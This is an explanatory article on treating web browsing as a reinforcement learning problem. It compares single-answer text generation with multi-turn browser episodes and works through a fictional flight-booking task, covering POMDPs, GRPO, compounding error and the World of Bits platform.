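# Web browsing as a reinforcement learning problem, and how it differs from single-turn text generation

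## Background: reinforcement learning and the training of single answers

A web-browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser. The model receives a page, as text or a screenshot, and responds with an action such as clicking or typing. The browser carries out the action and returns the resulting page, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. It can train both browsing agents and the more familiar language models that write one answer to one prompt. The same mathematics covers both, because a single answer is the case in which the process lasts one step.

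Reinforcement learning distinguishes between an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which the agent acts on and gets responses from. In web browsing, the agent is the language model, and the environment consists of the browser, the websites and the program that scores the task. Training changes the model's parameters and leaves the browser unchanged. People often confuse the model with the browser because "browser agent" sounds like the name of one thing.

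### The decision process

*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes the interaction as a loop. On each step, the agent receives some indication of the environment's state and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the environment returns a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, so it has to find out by trying.

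The usual formal version of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write as a tuple $(S, A, p, R, \rho)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has a simple example, a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F, and it gives each part a plain meaning:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, here the temperature of the room.
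- $A$ is the set of actions: heater on, heater off.
- $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The thermostat influences the temperature, but physics determines how fast the room warms.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward, here 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.
- $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, the temperatures at which an attempt may begin.

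"Markov" means that, under $p$, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The definition also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which no browser agent does.

The rule by which the agent acts is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is not in the tuple. An MDP is a problem, and a policy is one candidate solution to it. When a policy runs in an environment it produces a trajectory, the full record of one attempt from the first state to the last action. The aim of training is a policy with a high expected reward,

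$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the attempt, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance, and chance enters from both sides. A policy may pick different actions in the same state, and an environment may respond differently to the same action. In a made-up exchange that Kaelbling and colleagues use as an illustration, the agent takes action 2 in state 65 twice. The first time it earns 7 units and lands in state 15; the second time it earns 5 and lands in state 44.

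### One answer, two descriptions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 32,000 of them in the early LLaMA models). Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the longer text. This continues until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write as

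$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

If a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?", a good answer might be "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, so the result is 408." A short program, the checker, finds the final number and compares it with 408 to determine the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of reward, giving 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it is not. For tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a pleasant summary, developers often train a second model on human comparisons of answers and use its score as the reward.

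There are two standard ways to describe this as an MDP. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole answer as one action. The state is the prompt, and the episode ends once the model has responded. The paper calls this a "degenerate" MDP, with horizon $T = 1$. It is close to what the older literature calls a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and must find out which pays best by pulling their levers. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, so the gambler has nothing to plan for. In the language-model version, the prompt determines which row of machines the gambler faces, and every possible answer is a lever.

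In the other description, each token is an action. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far. Adding a new token to the end of that text gives the next state with probability 1. Chaudhari and colleagues set up text generation the same way, and list the certainty of the transition and the very large number of available actions among its special properties.

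| | Whole answer as the action | Token as the action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | "What is 17 × 24?" | "What is 17 × 24?" |
| An action | the complete worked answer | one token, such as "340" |
| Next state | none, the episode ends | the text so far plus "340" |
| Reward | 1 or 0 for the complete answer | 0 until the last token, then 1 or 0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | one for each token |

The two columns describe the same training problem. In any MDP, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. When the actions are tokens, every transition has probability 1, so for a given prompt the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Every reward before the last is zero, so the sum of the rewards is the reward for the whole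 answer. Each answer therefore has the same probability and reward under either description, and the expected reward is also the same. Chaudhari and colleagues make this reduction explicitly for rewards that come only after the complete output. *From r to Q* (2024) switches between the two descriptions, using one notation for whole responses and another for tokens.

The token and whole-answer descriptions are equivalent only when $\gamma = 1$. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a correct answer of 10 tokens would be worth 0.91 and one of 100 tokens 0.37, so only the token description would favour shorter answers. Lambert reports that almost all training from human feedback omits discounting because the score is given to the complete response. He adds that discounting may matter again for agents that browse the web, whose steps are separate decisions with separate consequences.

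Under either description, nothing outside the model responds while it is writing its answer. When the model writes "340", that text is added, but no page loads and no price changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the main advantage of the one-step view as not needing to explore how the environment behaves. The checker responds only after the last token, when the model can no longer use the result to change its answer. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens and revisit its own mistakes before giving a number, but the attempt is still a single turn.

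### The one-step policy gradient

The objective for single answers is the expected reward over prompts $x$ from a training set $D$ and answers $y$ from the model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right].$$

If the model gets 17 × 24 right a quarter of the time, then $J$ for that prompt is 0.25. To raise $J$, training uses its gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases $J$ fastest.

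At first sight this looks impossible. The checker is an ordinary program that returns 1 or 0, and there is no way to differentiate it. But the parameters do not appear in the checker. For one prompt, $J$ is the sum over all possible answers of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x, y)$, and only the first factor depends on $\theta$. The chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Put this into the sum and it becomes an average over the model's own answers again:

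$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The second form follows because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It combines the two descriptions of text generation, since the reward for the whole answer multiplies a sum over tokens. In practice, one samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. This is the policy gradient method, and its basic algorithm is called REINFORCE.

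Lambert derives the formula for trajectories of any length. The probability of a trajectory depends on the transition probabilities, but these do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and they drop out. A browsing agent can therefore be trained without a model of how a website works, as long as it can take actions on the site and its attempts can be scored.

REINFORCE in this bare form is noisy. With rewards of 1 and 0, it also learns only from correct answers, because the gradient of a wrong answer is multiplied by zero. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, an estimate of how well the model usually does on that prompt, and use the difference $R(x,y) - b(x)$, called the advantage, as the weight. With a baseline of 0.25, a correct answer to the multiplication has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, so training now makes the wrong answer less likely. The baseline does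 not bias the gradient estimate, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so pushing every answer up by the same amount has no effect on average. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same weight to show that the gradient for language models is directly analogous to the classical one for many-step problems.

### GRPO for single answers

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind much of the early work on chat models, gets its baseline from a second network, typically as large as the model itself, that it trains to predict the eventual reward from each partial answer. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, avoid such networks because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to make them reliable in a general way.

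Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, does without the second network. It has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines it, for a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

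where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose the model answers the multiplication four times and gets 408, 398, 418 and 384. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Suppose the second attempt was "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, so 398". The mistake is the 58, but training also makes the correct "340" less likely. Over many attempts this effect tends to cancel out, because "340" also appears in correct answers. Giving every token the same advantage is a crude form of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a later reward or the lack of one.

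The parameters then move to increase an objective that Lambert gives token by token. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes its advantage multiplied by a clipped ratio,

$$u_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i \,\min(w_{i,t},\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i \ge 0, \\ A_i \,\max(w_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i < 0, \end{cases}$$

and the objective averages these contributions over each answer and over the group, then subtracts a penalty:

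$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \frac{u_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the current model's probability for a token divided by the probability the model gave that token when it wrote the answer. It starts at 1 and changes as training uses the same batch of answers for several updates. Clipping limits this change. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it stops training from further raising the probability of a token in a successful answer once that probability has risen by more than 20%, and from further lowering the probability of a token in a failed answer once it has fallen by more than 20%. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes distance from a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Many recent systems for training on checkable problems omit this penalty.

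Correcting token by token is slightly inexact when the answers come from an older version of the model. Zheng and colleagues point out that the exact correction is the probability ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of all the token ratios and varies too much to use. The token-level version is a first-order approximation, accurate only while the old and new models are close, and longer answers require them to be closer. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.01% more likely, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. At 0.1% per token, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.

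Three properties of GRPO carry over to longer tasks. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, one success in sixteen attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in a group that is half right gets 1. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division, but notes a drawback, since a rare success on a hard question may be exactly what the model should learn from. The factor $1/|y_i|$ weights each token of a short answer more heavily than each token of a long one.

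The method also assumes that several attempts can begin from exactly the same state. This assumption is easy to meet for a single answer, because the state is the prompt, which stays the same for every attempt.

### Why imitation usually comes first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already produces occasionally. If the model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a success less than 1% of the time, and nearly all the computation is wasted. Blind search is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ possible texts of twenty tokens.

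Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded demonstrations. Older papers on agents call it behaviour cloning. Someone supplies a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y^*$, and training raises $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the log-probability that the model would write that answer. Typically only the tokens of the answer count, not those of the prompt. Chaudhari and colleagues compare this update with the policy gradient, which it closely resembles. Supervised fine-tuning follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for answers from an expert, while the policy gradient follows $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for answers from the model. Imitation therefore involves no score and no failed attempts, and it tends to struggle on inputs unlike those in the demonstrations.

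Supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation, gets the model to the point where trial and error can work. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary text, so afterwards it may not answer questions at all. In Lambert's example, it might continue "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", which a checker would score 0 every time. Most of the published recipes he collects start with imitation, using about 10,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT, over 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe. Supervised fine-tuning still comes before reinforcement learning in the 2026 recipes that train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one.

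Supervised training usually comes before reinforcement learning for good reasons, but there are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues cite ToolRL, a project in which models with no demonstrations of tool use learned to correct their own faulty code through reinforcement learning alone. It is also unclear how much the choice of demonstrations matters in the long run. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found that different supervised starting points led to comparable final performance, provided that the reinforcement learning was stable and went on long enough. All of their models had some supervised start, though, so the experiments did not test whether a model could do without demonstrations.

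## One task written as a single answer and as a browser episode

Suppose a traveller tells a language model, "Book the cheapest refundable flight from Denver to New York on 12 March." The model could write a single answer, as it did for the multiplication, or work through a booking site in a browser. The flights and prices below are fictional.

### The single answer

The prompt contains a route, a date and a condition, but no fares. The model may know from its training data which airlines fly the route and roughly what they charge, so it can write a plausible answer such as "The 9:40 departure is usually the best value, at about $190 for a refundable ticket." A more careful model would say that it cannot look up live fares and explain how to find them. A human rater might give either answer a decent score. A checker that looks for a reservation gives both answers 0, as it would any other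 text, because writing text does not put a reservation in an airline's database. Training cannot help, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all score 0.

An easier version of the task would ask only for the name of the right flight. Some guesses would succeed, and training would strengthen whichever guess succeeded most often. The answer would still be a guess, because the right flight depends on that day's fares.

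### The browser episode

In the browser version, the traveller has signed in to a booking site that stores the passenger's details and a payment card. Three flights leave on 12 March. The 6:10 costs $148 and has no refundable fare. The 9:40 costs $189, or $264 with refunds. The 14:25 costs $212, or $239 with refunds, and one seat is left at that price. All of this is in the site's database when the episode begins, but the agent hasn't seen any of it yet. To keep the table short, one action fills in and submits a whole form, though many agents need a separate turn for each field.

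| Turn | Hidden state | Observation | Action | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All fares and seat counts | Empty search form | Submit Denver, New York, 12 March | The site stores the search and runs it | 0 |
| 2 | Refundable fares; one seat left at $239 | Three flights, at $148, $189 and $212 | Open the fare rules of the $148 flight | A panel opens; the database stays the same | 0 |
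| 3 | As in turn 2 | "No refunds" on the $148 flight | Switch on the "refundable only" filter | The site runs the search again | 0 |
| 4 | One seat left at $239; other customers are searching | Two flights, at $239 and $264 | Select the $239 fare | The site holds the seat for ten minutes | 0 |
| 5 | The hold and its expiry time | Passenger form with the stored details | Confirm the details | The site attaches the passenger to the seat | 0 |
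| 6 | The hold; the credit left on the card | Payment page, total $239 | Press "Pay" | The bank charges the card; the database gains a reservation | 0 |
| 7 | The reservation as the database records it | Confirmation page with a booking code | Report the flight and code, then stop | The episode ends and the checker reads the database | 1 |

The checker returns 1 if the database holds exactly one new reservation, for the right route and date, at the lowest refundable price. An agent that relied on the list at turn 2 would have chosen the 9:40 over the 14:25 and paid $25 too much.

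### The POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, write it for web agents as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$. The set of observations $\Omega$ and the observation function $O$ are new, and the other parts carry over from the MDP. In the flight task:

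- A state in $S$ covers the browser, the visitor's session and the site's database.
- The actions in $A$ include submitting a form, selecting a fare and giving a final answer.
- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describes how the browser and website respond.
- $R$ is 1 for a correct booking at the end and 0 at every other turn.
- The observations in $\Omega$ are pages, as text or as screenshots.
- $O(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1})$ gives the probability of each observation, given the current state and the action that led to it.

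Notation varies between papers. *Read More, Think More* (2026), for instance, uses $O$ for the set of observations and $\Omega$ for the function.

Researchers also differ on how much the state includes. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) defines it as the browser's internal configuration. *WILBUR* (2024) adds network requests and the website's backend, which runs on the company's servers. The flight task needs the wider definition because the last $239 seat is recorded in a database outside the browser.

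They also disagree about how random the web is. Lee and colleagues describe transitions as typically deterministic, with occasional pop-ups and network errors, and *TimeWarp* (2026) treats its own environment as deterministic. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) calls web tasks inherently stochastic because pages can change unpredictably. In the flight task, the randomness comes from other customers. On a private copy of the booking site, selecting the $239 fare always has the same result. On the live site, another customer may buy the seat after the list loads at turn 4 but before the agent selects the fare, and the same click then leads to a page saying the fare is no longer available.

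Zhang and colleagues compare the two settings element by element. The table follows their comparison, with the flight task filled in.

| Element | Single answer | Browser episode |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The browser, session and database, which change from turn to turn |
| Observation | The prompt, in full | One page, which shows part of the state |
| Action | A text | A text, or an operation on the environment |
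| Transition | To the end, with probability 1 | To a new state, according to $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ |
| Reward | One score for the text, $r(a)$ | A score on completion; optionally, smaller ones for progress |
| Horizon | $T = 1$ | $T > 1$, here 7 |
| Objective | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$ |

The action row separates the model's reasoning from its operations. Before selecting the $239 fare, the model may write a paragraph comparing the two flights. That text doesn't change the website, and it affects the episode only through the action that follows. In the browser episode, the discount also gives a shorter route to a correct booking a higher return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, the discounted return is 0.94 if the booking takes seven turns and 0.83 if it takes twenty.

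### Why a page is not the state

The page at turn 4 lists a seat at $239. It would look the same if another customer had bought that seat a second ago. The seat counts are stored in the airline's database and the hold is stored in the session, but the page shows only what its designers chose to display.

Hidden information causes the most trouble when two states look alike but call for different actions. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. It may reach either of two places that both look like "hall", and the printer lies in a different direction from each. Any fixed rule based only on the current observation takes infinitely many steps on average. Choosing at random works better, and the best such rule goes east about 60% of the time. To do really well, the agent has to remember where it has been.

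A booking site can show the agent the same page in two different situations. Suppose the agent presses "Pay" at turn 6 and the connection times out. The error page is the same whether or not the bank charged the card. Pressing "Pay" again completes the booking if the card wasn't charged, but buys a second ticket if it was.

The usual remedy is to let the policy depend on the history, everything the agent has observed and done so far:

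$$H_0 = (o_0), \qquad H_{t+1} = (H_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The policy is then $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)$. With the history, the agent can at least tell that it has already pressed "Pay". It still doesn't know whether the payment went through. What a history supports is a belief state, a probability for each state the environment might be in, which Bayes' rule updates after every action and observation. Suppose that in 70% of such time-outs the charge has gone through. The agent opens the "My trips" page and finds no booking. If that page is slow to update and misses a completed booking 10% of the time, the probability that the bank charged the card falls to

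$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1} \approx 0.19.$$

Paying again now would carry about a one-in-five risk of buying two tickets, so checking once more may be worth a turn.

The history can stand in for the state because it contains all the evidence the agent has. Given the history and the next action, the probabilities of the next observation and reward are fixed. A POMDP is therefore also an MDP whose states are histories, so the mathematics of MDPs applies to it. In a language-model agent, the surrounding software places the history in the model's context, which is the text the model can process at one time. The model then picks an action from that context without explicitly calculating beliefs.

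### When the history no longer fits

The history grows with every turn, but the model's context is limited. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, separate three properties that people often confuse. The horizon is a property of the task, context length is a property of the model, and memory is a property of the whole system, which may keep information outside the context. Seven turns of flight booking would fit in the context of most current models, but longer tasks need more room. When Savadikar and colleagues kept every observation, the prompt reached about 90,000 tokens by step 30, although each observation covered only the visible part of a page. Screenshots take up even more room, and *WebGym* (2026) reports that a complete history of them exceeds the context of even the most advanced vision models.

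Developers therefore give the model a shortened history. Some keep the last few observations. TimeWarp keeps the latest page and the model's own earlier responses. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the latest page and a list of past actions, because storing every page as HTML would take too many resources.

Any of these shortcuts can merge two different histories into one context, so the agent can't tell them apart. If the flight agent kept only its actions, its notes at turn 4 would record that it had opened the fare rules of the $148 flight, but not that the fare was non-refundable. Savadikar and colleagues describe a real case from a shopping site, where the task was to name the reviewers who mentioned good fingerprint resistance. The two relevant reviews never appeared on screen together. An agent that rewrote its notes at each step recorded the first reviewer,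 Rachel, then dropped her when it added the second, and answered with only one name. Rewriting also lost error messages. After the environment rejected an invalid action, the notes still contained the error message two steps later in about a quarter of trajectories, and five steps later in fewer than 1%. Agents that lost the message sometimes tried the same action again.

### What actions do in an episode

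Opening the fare rules at turn 2 earned no reward and changed nothing in the database, but it was useful because of what the agent learned. Suppose an agent knows that one of two flights has the cheaper refundable fare but not which one. If it chooses immediately, it succeeds half the time. If it looks first, it always succeeds, so an action with a reward of 0 raises the expected total reward from 0.5 to 1. This kind of action isn't possible when the task is written as a single answer, because the agent can't receive new information before the episode ends.

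Other actions have effects outside the browser. Selecting the fare at turn 4 takes the last seat away from other customers, and pressing "Pay" moves money. The browser's back button restores an earlier page, but it doesn't necessarily restore the site's earlier state. *WebOperator* (2025), an agent that searches through alternative sequences of actions, has to rebuild that state by opening the nearest saved address and repeating the clicks that followed it. It does this in a separate tab and gives up if the result doesn't match its record, since the site may have changed in the meantime. Clicking "back" doesn't undo a payment. The traveller could cancel the refundable ticket, but that is a new action with its own consequences.

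Lasting changes also complicate GRPO, which compares several attempts from the same starting state. If the first attempt buys the last $239 seat, the next one starts from a different state. For tasks that modify a website, Savadikar and colleagues give each attempt its own copy of the website.

Mistakes affect what the agent sees afterwards. If it enters 21 March instead of 12 March, every later page is well formed and consistent but for the wrong date. A model trained by imitation is especially vulnerable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that one error can take the learner to observations that never occur in the expert's demonstrations, where further errors become more likely. Some agents get stuck. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 trajectories of a small web agent and found that in 29% it clicked the same spot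 at least four times while the page stayed the same. In another 22% it went back three or more times.

The agent must also decide when to stop. The marker that ends a single-turn answer also ends the episode, but in a browser it ends only a turn, so the agent needs a separate action to finish the task. Stopping at turn 5 leaves a seat on hold and no ticket, while continuing after turn 7 risks a second booking. The software may also end an episode after execution errors, too many repeated actions or a maximum number of steps, as *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes. A step limit can fail an agent that would have succeeded with more steps, so the measured success rate depends partly on the limit the developer chooses.

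### Compounding error

A common argument holds that long tasks are hard because small errors add up. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the task needs every one of its $t$ steps to succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^t$. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. At 99%, the figure is 82%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$:

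$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, this gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. This gain of four percentage points in per-step accuracy makes the feasible task five times as long, so progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long tasks.

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes every step has the same, independent chance of success and the model never corrects a mistake. Both assumptions are doubtful even for a single answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses computer scientist Yann LeCun's well-known version of the argument, which applies the formula to individual tokens. With one error per thousand tokens, a solution of 10,000 tokens would have less than a 0.01% chance of being correct. Reasoning models routinely produce correct solutions of that length, partly because they repair errors along the way.

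An error at one step can also make errors at later steps more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum, looking up one number per turn in a list that was always in view. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, kept the sum correct through all 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the history. The more they planted, the more errors the models made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The effect therefore depends on training, and it may be weaker in current agents than in those of 2025.

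The pattern is less certain in records of real tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord later withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish whether the risk falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline. For example, if an agent has 99% accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, an average of 63% of attempts survive the first ten steps, and 75% of those survive the next ten. The risk appears to fall, although it is constant within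 each task, because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed.

Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model (a baseline to compare results with) rather than an established law, which seems right.

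Recovery changes the arithmetic most. If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do lasting harm, the chance of success becomes

$$\big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^t.$$

*BEAP-Agent* (2026), a system that can return to earlier states of a graphical interface, tried to do so in 35.8% of tasks. It reached a valid state in 65.5% of these attempts, taking 2.7 steps on average. With 95% accuracy per step and a recovery rate of $r = 0.655$, the chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 71%, ignoring the extra steps recovery takes. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents took over tasks in which something had already gone wrong, and they recovered in only 4.5% to 10% of 2,250 cases, depending on the test condition. With $r = 0.1$, the chance of success is only 40%.

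The two rates measure different things. BEAP-Agent's figure counts only its attempts to go back, so it leaves out errors the agent never noticed. The wrong date in the flight search is easy to fix once the agent sees it, but nothing on the page marks it as wrong. Other missteps need no repair. Opening the rules of the $148 flight took the agent one turn, and the booking still succeeded. The formula treats every action as either right or fatal, so it doesn't account for missteps like this one.

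### Is an episode just one long text?

One could reasonably object that none of this is new, since a browser episode can be seen as a long answer with some web pages in the middle. The software could write the instruction, pages, reasoning and actions in sequence in a single file. The model would still predict each token from the tokens before it, and a checker would score the result.

The description of the file is accurate, but it leaves out who wrote each part. Here is a stretch of it from turns 4 and 5:

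| Text in the file | Written by | Can training make it more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of two flights, at $239 and $264 | Environment | Only by changing the actions that led there |
| "The 14:25 is cheaper, so I will take it." | Policy | Yes |
| The command that selects the $239 fare | Policy | Yes |
| A passenger form with a total of $239 | Environment | Only by changing the actions that led there |

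The same division appears in the probability of a trajectory, including the hidden states:

$$\rho(s_0)\,O(o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{t} \underbrace{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)}_{\text{policy}}\; \underbrace{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)}_{\text{environment}}.$$

For a single answer, every environment factor after the prompt is 1, so the earlier formula contained only the model's token probabilities. In a browser, these factors depend on the website. Cheng and colleagues therefore mark each token by its origin, so that only the policy's own tokens contribute to the training update.

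Most of the file comes from the environment. Savadikar and colleagues found that a prompt containing every past page reached 90,000 tokens by step 30, while a different agent's prompt, which contained past reasoning and actions but only the current page, reached 9,000. A language model could complete the file by writing the missing pages itself, including a convincing confirmation with a booking code, but the traveller would have no ticket.

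The reward also depends on something outside the file. After the payment time-out, two attempts could contain exactly the same tokens but get different rewards, because the checker finds a reservation in the database for only one of them. For 17 × 24, the checker needs only the answer and the number 408.

Developers can still train a browsing model on single decisions, as in the single-turn setting. Zhuang and colleagues split recorded episodes into separate decisions, each with a page, a list of past actions and a known correct next action. The model gets a reward of 1 for matching that action exactly or 0.1 for getting only the action type right, plus a small reward for correct formatting. This worked better than imitation alone on a set of office tasks. But the method needs a known correct action for every page, and the model never has to deal with a page that its own mistake produced.

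We need experiments to find out whether training methods for single answers also work on whole episodes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, applied PPO and GRPO to four small environments and found that performance often improved at first and then collapsed, with the model repeating the same stock reasoning. They attribute this to multi-turn training, but this explanation is incomplete, because training also collapsed on a task with only a single turn and went well on a simulated web shop.

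## World of Bits: the browser packaged as a training environment

Reinforcement learning in a browser predates the language models now used for browsing. Around 2017, many researchers worked with video games, because a game already has a screen to observe, a fixed set of moves and a score. A website has no score, and its owner may redesign it at any time. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues set out to make web pages usable for training despite these problems. Their agents were neural networks trained from scratch, so they started without a pretrained model's knowledge of language and websites.

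### A browser behind a standard interface

A learning program usually interacts with a reinforcement learning environment through two operations. "Reset" starts a new episode and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. Shi and colleagues put a Chrome browser behind this interface so that algorithms written for games could run on web pages.

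Each observation contains the pixels on the screen and the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements from which a browser builds a page. The actions are mouse and keyboard inputs, such as moving the cursor, clicking, dragging and pressing keys. There is no command for "submit the form", so the agent has to move the cursor to the button and click. The page also runs in real time. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, point out that a busy computer can delay the effect of an action unpredictably.

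The platform has three sets of tasks, each with its own reward:

- MiniWoB consists of small artificial pages, 160 by 210 pixels, with instructions such as "click the button", "pick this date" or "forward this email". A program in the page checks the result and returns a reward from −1 for failure to 1 for success. A slow success earns less than a quick one.
- FormWoB uses the flight search forms of real airlines. The instruction gives the airports and dates, and the reward is the fraction of fields that the agent got right in the form it submitted.
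- QAWoB uses questions that crowdworkers wrote about real websites. The workers also recorded themselves finding the answers, and the reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches theirs.

The last two sets need real websites to stay the same throughout training. Shi and colleagues achieved this by recording HTTP traffic, the requests a browser sends and the responses the site's server returns. While a crowdworker demonstrates a task, the software saves each request with its response. During training, the agent's browser does not connect to the live site. If the agent's click sends a request that matches a saved one, the environment returns the saved response, and the page loads as it did for the worker.

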